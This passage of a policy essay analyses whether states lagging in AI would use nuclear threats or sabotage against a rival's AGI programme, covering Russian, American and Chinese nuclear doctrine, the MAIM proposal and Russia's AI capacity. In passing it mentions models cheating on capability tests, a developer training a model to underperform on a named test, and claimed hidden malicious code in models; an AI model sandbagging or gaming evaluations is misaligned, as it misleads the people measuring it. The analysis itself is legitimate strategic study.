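A state that issues an ultimatum over AGI has to tell its rival which step to avoid. A lagging state could do this in its declaratory doctrine, its public account of when it would use nuclear weapons. Russia could add such a clause quickly, because its president sets the policy by decree. China would first have to give up its 1964 promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Neither country has named a rival's AI as a trigger. A nuclear threshold for AI would be hard to define, because AI advances in small steps and nobody can measure it precisely enough to say when it has crossed a line. It is easier to warn a rival against disabling one's nuclear forces, by whatever means, and Russia and the United States already do that.

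### Precise and vague thresholds

A leader can ignore his own doctrine, so it can only change what a rival expects him to do. If the threshold is precise, the rival knows exactly what to avoid. Everyone can see if the rival crosses it, so the leader must then act or lose face. That makes the threat more believable, but the rival also learns how far it can safely go. A vague threshold leaves the rival unsure where the line is and lets the leader decide later whether a particular step was bad enough to act on, but the rival may conclude that he will never decide to act.

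American doctrine combines specific examples with flexible wording. The Obama administration referred broadly to "extreme circumstances" in which it might use nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) kept that phrase and added examples, including attacks on nuclear forces and on their command and warning systems. Two of the review's main writers denied that this changed when a president might order a nuclear strike, according to Defense News' *Yes, a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018). Rivals can learn from the examples which targets are especially dangerous to attack. But under the review's wording, extreme circumstances "could include" such attacks, so the president remains free not to respond with nuclear weapons.

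### What Russia's doctrine already covers

Russia's doctrine lists the dangers that its nuclear forces are meant to deter and, separately, a narrower set of conditions in which it might use them. A new technology can therefore be listed as a danger without being a condition for nuclear use.

The 2020 version, translated in CNA's *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), lists six dangers, including missile defences, hypersonic weapons, combat drones and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. The current version, which Russia's foreign ministry published as *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), lists ten and adds anti-satellite weapons. Both count creating strike systems in space as a danger, as well as deploying them, so Russia already claims to deter some of its rivals' weapons development. Neither list includes AI,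 though they do include several weapons that AGI might make cheaper.

Russia's conditions for nuclear use changed more. In 2020, a conventional attack had to threaten the existence of the Russian state to permit a nuclear response. Since November 2024, it need only create a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Russia also added a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones across its border as a condition.

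Under both versions of Russia's doctrine, Russia may use nuclear weapons if an adversary's actions affect critical state or military infrastructure and so disrupt its ability to retaliate. This is the condition most relevant to AI, and it doesn't specify the means. If a rival's AI broke into the Russian command network and disabled part of it, Putin could say that the condition, as written, had been met.

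He could not say this about an American laboratory that trained a more capable model. All the conditions require an attack on Russia, its allies or its forces, or reliable data that one is on the way. The phrase "critical threat" applies only to aggression with conventional weapons, though it sounds broad enough to cover a rival's AGI. Russia would have to add a new condition or go beyond its published policy to threaten nuclear war over research.

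A state losing the AI race might prefer to make the threat privately. Russia's nuclear doctrine, as published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, allows the president to inform other governments that Russia is ready to use nuclear weapons, and one of its stated principles is to keep adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of any use. A private message would also be easier to withdraw than a published clause.

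### How American doctrine treats new technology

The United States leads in AI, so it has little reason to threaten anyone over AGI. But American officials have thought about losing their deterrent to a technological surprise. The 2018 review gives the example of a breakthrough that makes American nuclear forces, or the systems that command them, highly vulnerable to attack, and concludes that this would dramatically affect the forces and policy the country needs. The review proposes hedging against this with an arsenal flexible enough to adapt. It does not suggest threatening a state that is close to a breakthrough.

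The same review's policy on countries without nuclear weapons comes closer to a technology clause. The United States promises not to use nuclear weapons against such countries if they comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2018 it reserved the right to adjust that promise as the technology for "non-nuclear strategic attack" evolved and spread. A lagging state could copy this wording. But the clause applies to countries without nuclear weapons, and it is a warning that policy may change rather than a threat to use nuclear weapons.

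The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, written under President Biden, limits the non-nuclear attacks that American nuclear weapons are meant to deter to a "narrow range" with strategic effects. Officials considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, or declaring that the weapons' sole purpose was to deter nuclear attack. They rejected both because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage. New technology has therefore already stopped one government from narrowing its nuclear threats, though keeping an existing threat is a much smaller step than making a new one.

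The Pentagon does not plan to issue a new Nuclear Posture Review. Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). The Pentagon is instead reviewing its nuclear strategy and its guidance to commanders. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon will not publish the result. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that officials expect declaratory policy to stay the same and the review to recommend more options for limited nuclear use.

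The review could matter a good deal to a state worried about AGI because, NBC News reported, it would put less emphasis on damage limitation, the requirement that American forces be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be launched. Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that this requirement encourages Russia and China to fire sooner in a crisis. Colby also said of the United States and China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate", which is close to the assurance a state behind in AI would want. But the review is unpublished, so Moscow and Beijing can't read it, and a later administration could reverse the change.

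### China's pledge leaves no room for an AI trigger

China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", a pledge it repeated in November 2025 in the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). Naming a rival's AI as a nuclear trigger would contradict this pledge, since AI research is not a nuclear attack. It would also embarrass the government, which says it has never threatened anyone with nuclear weapons and urges the other nuclear powers to renounce first use.

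Chinese officials do connect AI with the nuclear balance. According to the white paper, military AI, missile defence, space and cyberspace are changing the traditional relationship between offence and defence and creating new challenges for strategic stability. This is the fear behind the use-it-or-lose-it argument, stated officially but in very general terms. The section on military AI calls for human control of weapons and for international rules, but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Elsewhere China lists its own remedies, such as better early warning and forces more likely to survive an attack.

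China could drop the pledge in a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that the white paper gives only a limited explanation for China's large nuclear build-up. Still, dropping the pledge over AI would alarm every country near China, including those it isn't trying to coerce.

### No known official threat over AI

No Russian, Chinese or American official seems to have publicly tied nuclear use to a rival's progress in AI. American and Russian officials have each described the other's military AI as a threat, but that is a much weaker claim than calling it a reason to use nuclear weapons. Even Dmitry Medvedev, who has made many of Russia's most extreme threats, links them to Ukraine. In Kyiv Post's *Medvedev Revives Nuclear Apocalypse Threats*, for example, he calls a nuclear apocalypse "realistically possible" in the context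 of that war.

The official debate about AI and nuclear weapons is mostly about whether a machine might decide to launch. Governments increasingly agree that it should not. But Daryl Kimball points out in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that they have no agreed definitions or rules for putting even this principle into practice. They would find it harder to agree on what counts as a dangerous lead in AI.

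A government may have made a threat in private, or an official may have made one in a little-noticed speech. The lack of known threats could also mean that leaders in Moscow and Beijing don't yet believe AGI could disarm them, and it doesn't show how they would behave if they came to believe it.

### Drafting an AI threshold

A usable threshold would have to describe something the rival can avoid and both governments can detect. Crossing it would have to harm the lagging state's deterrent enough to make a nuclear response believable. The rival would also need time to comply, because the lagging state might not discover a forbidden system until months after the rival had built it.

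Suppose Russia announced that it would treat any AI system able to outperform human experts at most military research as a threat to its existence. This capability threshold would cover what Russia actually feared, but nobody could reliably tell when a model had crossed it. A model's score depends partly on the harness, the software that connects it to a test. Suppose a model scored 60 per cent with a plain harness and 95 per cent with one that helped it manage its memory. If the doctrine set the limit at 80 per cent, Washington could accurately cite the lower score and Moscow the higher one.

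Testers also have to decide how to count attempts in which a model cheats. Suppose the doctrine instead set its limit at completing, half the time, tasks that take a skilled human 40 hours, roughly a working week. The same model might score 10 hours if testers count cheating as failure and 100 if they count it as success, so their choice would determine whether it exceeded the limit.

Better tests might narrow such gaps, but they would still measure general skill. A specialised system may be very good at finding submarines even if it does badly on puzzles, and a model that solves every puzzle may be no help. The leading state could secretly test for that ability, but it wouldn't share the result with the country whose submarines it was looking for. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the test named in the doctrine.

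A limit on the size of a computing cluster would be easier to check. Russia might say that no site may contain more than a million advanced chips, and use satellites to look for the buildings and power lines. But size is a poor guide to danger. As with a cap on training runs, better methods can soon achieve the same result with far fewer chips, and a company could divide the work between several smaller sites. A huge cluster might also be serving ordinary customers. Russia would have to revise the limit often, and each revision would give American officials more reason to doubt that Russia had ever meant to fight a nuclear war over the old one.

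The third option is to forbid particular military uses, such as putting thousands of missile interceptors into orbit or interfering with Russia's warning satellites. These uses would harm the deterrent directly, so a threat of severe response would be easier to believe. The rival could also comply without closing its laboratories. Because it has not yet taken the forbidden step, the threat would only have to deter it from acting, which is generally easier than compelling it to stop something it is already doing.

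The weakness of setting the threshold at weapons deployment is that other countries can't see some military uses of AI. They can count interceptors as rockets carry them into orbit, but a navy could install better submarine-tracking software overnight on ships that had been at sea for years. The threshold would also come late, because by the time the leading state deployed the forbidden weapons, it might have had AGI for years and be able to build far more of them quickly. A lagging state would have to accept that risk in return for a threshold its rival could recognise.

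A clause about military uses doesn't need to mention AI, because Russia would care little whether a person or a machine wrote the code that disabled its command network. The Russian and American texts already work roughly this way. They leave a rival free to develop AGI but warn against its most dangerous potential use.

### Advances too small to fight over

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. He doubts that any single moment will offer one country complete dominance, and sees no obvious point at which a rival should attack. He accepts that a government might still panic if it believed otherwise.

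The leading state could exploit this. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how the United States might use salami tactics. It would enlarge its computing capacity and training runs so gradually that China never sees a clear reason to act. A cluster that grows by 10 per cent every three months more than doubles in two years, though no single expansion looks like a cause for war.

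The earlier worked example shows why small steps are hard to deter. A threat with a 20 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of causing a war was worthwhile if it could remove a danger of more than 25 per cent. Now suppose the rival's next step adds only two percentage points to the danger, and the threat can prevent only that step. If being disarmed by the rival is a loss of 80 for the lagging state, preventing the step is worth 1.6, and a 20 per cent chance of preventing it is worth about 0.3. If war is a loss of 100, a 5 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of 5. The expected loss from making the threat is far larger than the expected gain, and the same would be true at each later step of that size.

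The lagging state would do better to object to the whole programme at once, but it would then again be demanding a halt, which its rival would find hard to accept and would struggle to prove it had carried out.

### When a rival ignores the line

Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine did not stop Ukraine from firing American-made missiles into Russia. The Belfer Center at Harvard noted that Ukraine was striking the Bryansk region with them as Putin signed the text. In *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs interpreted the text as an attempt to intimidate NATO countries and did not think it made nuclear use in the current war more likely.

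Vague wording made it easier for Putin not to retaliate, because he could maintain that the missiles had not created a "critical threat" to Russian sovereignty, and nobody could prove that he had broken his word. He would have had no such excuse if he had promised a nuclear response to the first American-made missile that landed in Russia. A leader who set a precise limit on computing clusters would also have no excuse once a satellite photographed an oversized building.

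China has a similar problem. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and that American leaders might mistakenly dismiss a serious one.

Failing to enforce an AI threshold probably wouldn't damage a state's basic deterrent very much. If Russia did nothing about an American data centre that crossed its threshold, American officials would have good reason to doubt its next warning over AI. But they would learn little about whether Russia would retaliate after losing Moscow, because far more would be at stake.

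### Whether a vague warning could still work

Delaney also gives the best reply to these objections, which is that ambiguity can deter too. No one knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is still more careful than if it knew NATO would never fire. American leaders might likewise slow down without knowing where China's limit was.

To see when this is likely to work, suppose the leading state plans five advances in AI, and a vague line is equally likely to be at any of them. The table gives the chance that the state's next advance triggers a response if none of the earlier ones did.

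| Next advance | Precise line at the fifth advance | Vague line that certainly exists | Vague line with a 10% chance of existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% | 2% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 2% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 2% |

If the leading state is certain that a line exists, a vague line makes it careful from the start, whereas a precise one would let it make four advances safely. But if it thinks the warning is probably a bluff, it sees little risk in any advance.

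Russian pilots have good reason to believe NATO's warning, because air forces do shoot down intruders. A nuclear warning over AI research would be much harder to believe, because no state has ever used nuclear weapons to stop a technology, and no official is known to have threatened to do so over AI. Even a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war might make an American president more cautious about a step of little value, but it probably wouldn't persuade him to give up AGI. To make the warning more convincing, the lagging state would have to back it with a risky action, such as putting its nuclear forces on alert.

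## Would a lagging state sabotage AI projects and rely on its arsenal for protection?

A lagging state that can't credibly threaten nuclear war over AI research could sabotage the research instead, for example by hacking the computers that train its rival's next model. It would rely on its nuclear weapons to limit the response. If American leaders discovered the sabotage, they would have to decide how hard to hit back at a country that can destroy their cities.

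A nuclear arsenal is better suited to protecting a state that sabotages AI projects than to backing an ultimatum. The lagging state would be deterring a major attack on itself, and the sabotage could work without the United States agreeing to anything.

Russia may already be relying on its nuclear arsenal for protection while it carries out sabotage in Europe. In July 2024 parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at freight centres in Leipzig and Birmingham. Western officials blamed Russian military intelligence, and Moscow denied involvement. European police made arrests and Poland closed a Russian consulate, but no government attacked Russia. Russia's nuclear weapons may have had little effect on that decision, since few countries would go to war over parcel fires.

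### Why nuclear weapons might make small attacks safer

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that a stable nuclear balance could make smaller conflicts more likely. If two states are each sure that the other will avoid nuclear war, they have less reason to fear that a small fight will grow into one. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. Robert Jervis developed the argument in the 1980s, but he also stressed that it has limits, because leaders can't be certain that a small fight will stay small, and the remaining chance of nuclear war makes them cautious.

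India and Pakistan have provided the hardest tests of this protection. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought for about two months to retake them and lost more than 500 soldiers, but it kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the line. Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure, after losing many of the posts.

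Pakistan's arsenal probably helped to limit India's response, though India also held back to win foreign sympathy. But the arsenal didn't help Pakistan keep the posts it had seized at Kargil. The two countries had fought three wars before either tested a nuclear device, so they might have clashed there even without nuclear weapons.

The political scientist S. Paul Kapur argued in 2005 that Kargil fits the paradox badly. India had the stronger conventional forces, so if both sides had ruled out nuclear war, India could have retaliated as hard as it liked. Kapur thinks Pakistan took the risk because the danger of a larger war turning nuclear restrained India and brought in outside mediators. If he is right, a weaker state that attacks a stronger one benefits from some danger of nuclear war.

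By May 2025 India was willing to go much further. On 22 April gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Both countries then used drones and missiles, and India struck several air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the arsenal, but the defence minister later denied that it had met. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said India would not give in to nuclear blackmail.

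The 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan suggests that a nuclear arsenal may not protect a state from retaliation if it sabotages a nuclear-armed rival. India bombed Pakistani air bases, despite Pakistan's arsenal, in response to an attack in which Pakistan denied involvement. Fear of nuclear war may, however, have helped to end the fighting within four days.

Statistical studies of the paradox have produced conflicting results. In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus found that pairs of nuclear-armed states are much less likely to fight a war but more likely to have smaller military disputes, as the paradox predicts. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the question and found no significant effect on wars or smaller disputes. They pointed out that Rauchhaus's results implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs, which is hard to believe.

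Wars are too rare to settle this. If an ordinary pair of rivals had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to war each year, and nuclear weapons made no difference, there would still be a 61 per cent chance of finding no wars in 500 combined years of data on nuclear pairs. Small disputes are more common, so Bell and Miller's failure to find an increase in them is better evidence against the paradox than their result on wars.

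AI could make small attacks harder to contain. In *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, Johnson (2024) criticises the usual interpretation of the paradox for relying too heavily on the nuclear stalemate. Johnson uses fictional scenarios to show how AI-enabled weapons in a limited conflict could lead to a nuclear war that neither side intended. These scenarios illustrate a possible path to war but don't establish how likely it is.

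The paradox also assumes that both arsenals are secure, but a lagging state's arsenal would protect it less from retaliation as its rival's AI improved. That would give the lagging state's leaders a reason to begin sabotage early, but they would also have to consider that a rival that reached AGI anyway might punish them later.

### From spying to strikes on data centres

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence. It would fear that the rival would either use the system to dominate it or lose control of the system. The paper concludes that any state bidding for dominance should expect others to sabotage its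 project.

Their proposal has five main steps, from spying to wider conflict. The table's last column adds the response that a lagging state would want its nuclear weapons to prevent.

| Step | What it would achieve | What the saboteur's arsenal would have to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Shows which projects are dangerous | Very little, because states expect to be spied on |
| Covert sabotage | Delays a model or makes it worse | Little, because the rival may not notice and can sabotage back |
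| Open cyberattack | Visibly shuts down a data centre | Cyberattacks on the saboteur's power grid or armed forces |
| Strikes on data centres | Destroy the chips and buildings | Air or missile strikes on the saboteur's territory |
| Wider hostilities | Put pressure on the rival outside AI | A major war |

Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would be very hard to protect. Missiles could destroy an above-ground data centre. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers might still get in. Training is also unpredictable, so a laboratory might not realise that sabotage had caused a disappointing result.

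"Superintelligence Strategy" calls on governments to make the threat of sabotage more orderly. Each side would explain which steps it might take and in what order, so that the other would not mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. Companies would build large data centres away from cities. Inspectors would separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, perhaps using AI systems that report only whether a site is complying.

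The strangest part of the proposal is that states would agree not to protect their largest data centres too well. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Rivals can accept such a bargain, and that one lasted 30 years. But the superpowers were roughly equal in 1972, whereas a similar agreement on AI would require the United States to leave its lead open to sabotage. Weak security at a laboratory would also help criminals.

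### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that even a believable threat of sabotage would stop a rival. The rival would lose its programme whether it halted the work or was sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, makes a similar argument.

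Suppose a successful AGI project is worth 10 to the leading state and costs 1 to attempt. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it, the project still has an expected value of 2, twice its cost. The leading state would give up only if the chance of successful sabotage were above 90 per cent.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that sabotage can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. The rival might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. Protecting itself would leave it less money for research, and its refusal to negotiate would be evidence of hostile intentions.

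This is a good argument for sabotage, but mostly as a way to delay a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged machines at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. Investigators think it destroyed about 1,000 machines by early 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich much more uranium. A lagging state might likewise have to keep attacking for years, and each attack would add to the shared risk of war.

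### Finding and reaching the right target

A saboteur has to recognise a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest watching for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Abecassis objects that the recursion could finish within days or weeks, before other states could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years according to most projections.

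Delaney also expects a takeoff of months or years and thinks Chinese spies could follow it. But he warns that predicting its consequences would be much harder for them than tracking the research. He adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might notice the danger too late.

A frightened government could make the opposite mistake and attack too early, as Rehman and colleagues warn. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence makes war more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. The race would be dangerous even without MAIM, but a government with a sabotage plan ready could act on a false report much faster than one that had to make a plan first.

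A lagging state would have great difficulty bombing American AI laboratories, though its spies and hackers can reach them. Russian and Chinese intercontinental missiles are built to carry nuclear warheads, although the Pentagon said in 2023 that China might be exploring conventionally armed ones. If China fired a conventionally armed missile at a data centre in Virginia, American sensors would detect the launch but could not show whether the warhead was nuclear. The president might have to decide before the missile landed whether to retaliate.

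The United States would find an attack easier than China would, since it has bombers and many bases near China. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, criticises *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the American think tank CNAS, for discussing strikes on Chinese data centres. The editorial stresses that both countries are nuclear powers and says China will not let such a plan succeed. American officials could say the same about an attack on data centres in Virginia, so nuclear weapons protect data centres from attack as well as protecting a saboteur from retaliation.

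The leading state can also make its programme harder to stop. Delaney notes that it might move AI development underground or split a training run between many sites. Doing so would take time and money, which might let China catch up. China could also claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model. Even if the claim were false, the US military might not trust the model enough to use it in a disarming strike.

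Delaney combines these considerations into a rough forecast. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China delays American AI development by at least six months. If that also happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. The combined chance is about 25 per cent. These are personal judgements, and lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15 per cent, while raising each by ten would increase it to 39 per cent.

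### How the rival might respond

The United States has so far responded mildly to Chinese hacking. In 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently to prepare for disruption in a future crisis. The government issued public warnings and removed the group's malicious software from hundreds of devices. But the hackers had not yet disrupted anything, and the president would have faced much more pressure to retaliate if they had ruined a training run worth billions of dollars.

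A saboteur might gain time by hiding its role. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026 to explore this. Players acted as American policymakers in a scenario where China stirred up public anger about AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. They struggled to distinguish protest from foreign interference and to decide who was responsible in time to respond. Because RAND wrote the Chinese campaign into the scenario, the games are not evidence of China's willingness to attack.

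The disadvantage of secrecy is that a state can't use sabotage as a warning if its rival doesn't know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state no matter who poses it. That is true of the general risk, but if American engineers think a failed training run was an accident, they will start again. A saboteur that wants concessions has to reveal itself and risk retaliation.

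Mutual sabotage could become normal even if both countries would be better off without it. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Suppose each country gets 5 if neither sabotages the other, 2 if both do, and 6 if it alone does, which leaves its rival with 1. Both countries then sabotage and get 2 each, though both could have had 5.

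In the RAND model, the prospect of powerful new weapons and the option of striking first both make the race less stable. Surprisingly, so does repeating the game. Repetition often helps players cooperate because a country that sabotages its rival can expect to be punished later, but that threat matters less if AGI might make one country too strong for the other to punish. The model's results depend on the payoffs, which nobody can measure in the real world.

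RAND has also built a game, Breakwater, to study how real people might behave in such a race. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces the game, in which the United States and China compete to develop AGI. Its designers want to learn when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other down, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks players take, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. Either state could launch such attacks, including the leading one to protect its lead.

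RAND describes what it has learned from early plays of Breakwater as initial observations and hypotheses. The game is best suited to the question about beliefs, because researchers could give different players different forecasts and compare their decisions. It can't show how often a real government would attack, since the players don't risk their own cities.

### When sabotage replaces a nuclear threat and when it leads to one

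We can use the earlier worked example to compare sabotage with a nuclear threat. The lagging state again faces a 40 per cent chance of being disarmed. Being disarmed would be a loss of 80, and war a loss of 100. We assume that successful sabotage halves the chance of being disarmed by giving the state more time to protect its missiles. The chances in the table are illustrative.

| Option | Chance of war | Chance of success | Expected loss |
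|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0% | – | 32 |
| Threaten nuclear war | 5% | 20% | 29 |
| Covert sabotage | 1% | 50% | 25 |
| Strike on data centres | 15% | 70% | 31 |

Covert sabotage does better than a nuclear threat because it is less likely to cause a war and doesn't need the rival's consent. It would lose that advantage if the rival retaliated with sabotage that added more than about 4 to the lagging state's losses. Hedging is still the best single option, with an expected loss of 18 in the earlier example, but the lagging state could combine it with sabotage. Once hedging had cut the danger to 20 per cent, covert sabotage would reduce the expected loss by a further 3, before counting any retaliation, whereas a nuclear threat would increase it.

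A lagging state therefore has most reason to choose sabotage when it can infiltrate its rival's programme and use the extra time. China fits this description better than Russia. A six-month delay could let Chinese laboratories catch up, and China is also enlarging its arsenal. Russia has no frontier AI programme, so a delay would help it only if it could use the time to improve its nuclear forces. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack because it can't compete in AI.

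Better security in the leading state could push a desperate rival back towards nuclear threats. In the example, covert sabotage becomes a worse option than a threat once its chance of success falls below about 23 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their best models. American laboratories still have reason to improve security, because the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend also gives rivals less reason to attack. The danger is greatest if sabotage and hedging both fail.

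Successful sabotage could also lead to a nuclear threat. Suppose Chinese hackers shut down a large American data centre and the United States responded by disabling part of China's military network. Beijing might mistake this for the start of a disarming strike and put its missiles on alert to discourage further attacks. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions against American AI includes both conventional strikes and nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure, though he thinks each more extreme step is much less likely than the one before.

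A saboteur might also raise the nuclear danger on purpose. Kapur's explanation of Kargil implies that a weaker state gets little protection from its arsenal if its stronger rival is sure that a conflict will stay conventional. Once the United States began to retaliate, the lagging state might therefore try to make American leaders less sure of this by moving missiles out of their bases or warning that further attacks could lead to nuclear war. Such a warning would be easier to believe than an ultimatum over AI research, because American forces would already be attacking the country that made it.

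## Would Russia threaten, or build weapons that get around defences?

Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons and no AI model near the frontier, so it is the clearest case of a nuclear power that might threaten war over AGI. It was in a similar position in 2002, when the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences and Russian leaders feared that American interceptors would one day make their arsenal useless. Over the next two decades they protested, warned the European countries that agreed to host interceptors, and developed weapons to get around them. They never told the United States to stop or face nuclear war. They would probably respond to AGI in much the same way if they had enough time, but their new weapons took so long to build that a fast advance in AI could leave them no time to develop a countermeasure.

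### How far behind Russia is in AI

Russia has far too few advanced chips to compete at the frontier of AI. In 2025 the highest-ranked Russian machine on the TOP500, a public list of supercomputers, was still Chervonenkis, which the technology company Yandex built in 2021 with 1,592 Nvidia chips. The largest training runs elsewhere use tens of thousands of newer, faster chips. Owners enter the list voluntarily, so Russia may have bigger machines that it doesn't report.

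Since 2022, Western export controls have kept Russia from buying such chips legally, but smugglers still supply some. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers in five months. Each can hold eight AI chips, so the shipments may have contained nearly 8,900. That is several times as many as Chervonenkis has, but too few to match the best American laboratories.

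Russia's main AI developers are Yandex and Sber, a state-controlled bank. To save computing power, Yandex trained its YandexGPT 5 Pro model from a Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Sber says it trained its GigaChat models from scratch, and in November 2025 it let anyone download a version with 702 billion parameters. Neither company's models rank near the best American or Chinese ones. But Russia can run open Chinese models, so its armed forces may be able to use better AI than Russian companies can build.

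In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He took this back on 26 November 2026 at Sber's annual AI conference. Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026) quotes him as saying that even the latest AI "no longer guarantees technological superiority". He stressed the importance of using AI well, and proposed updating the national AI strategy, which runs to 2036. He acknowledged that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that he conceded some countries invest far more than Russia, but claimed that Russian talent gave it an advantage.

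Putin's main worry was dependence on foreign technology. He said foreign partners had abandoned Russian businesses, and that Russia must not again be in a position where "someone presses a button and everything stops working". He also warned that foreigners could secretly use their software to serve their own interests, and that AI could do harm in the military sphere, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*.

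None of these remarks suggests that Putin thinks AI could disarm Russia. He may not believe it could, or he may not want to call a race decisive when Russia is losing it. The second explanation is plausible because he called AI leadership decisive in 2017, when Russia had more hope of competing.

### Why American missile defence alarmed Russia

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as amended in 1974, allowed each superpower one defended site with at most 100 interceptors. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Bush wanted a defence against small arsenals such as the one North Korea was trying to build. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal, Russia abandoned START II, an arms treaty that had never come into force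 and would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Keeping those missiles was a cheap response, because the warheads on each one could occupy several interceptors.

Putin later gave another reason for the mild reaction. "I must say frankly we were not up to it then," he said of the early 2000s, according to Sputnik's *Straight Out of the Silo* (2026). Russia didn't use nuclear threats then, although a poor country with a large arsenal might seem to have every reason to, since it can't afford much else. But Putin also saw no immediate danger, so his restraint is weak evidence of how he would act if he saw one.

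The United States later deployed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia has about 1,596 warheads on deployed land-based and submarine missiles. If every interceptor stopped one warhead, more than 1,550 would still get through.

The 44 interceptors would matter much more after an American first strike. If the strike destroyed 95 per cent of those 1,596 warheads, about 80 would be left, and interceptors that never missed could stop more than half of them. In tests, interceptors have often missed, but Russian planners have to consider how many more the United States might build. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia's leaders have long been convinced that American missile defence is a real future risk to their ability to retaliate. According to the same paper, Russia is also modernising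 its arsenal to keep level with the United States, maintain its prestige and make up for weaker conventional forces.

### Warnings to Poland

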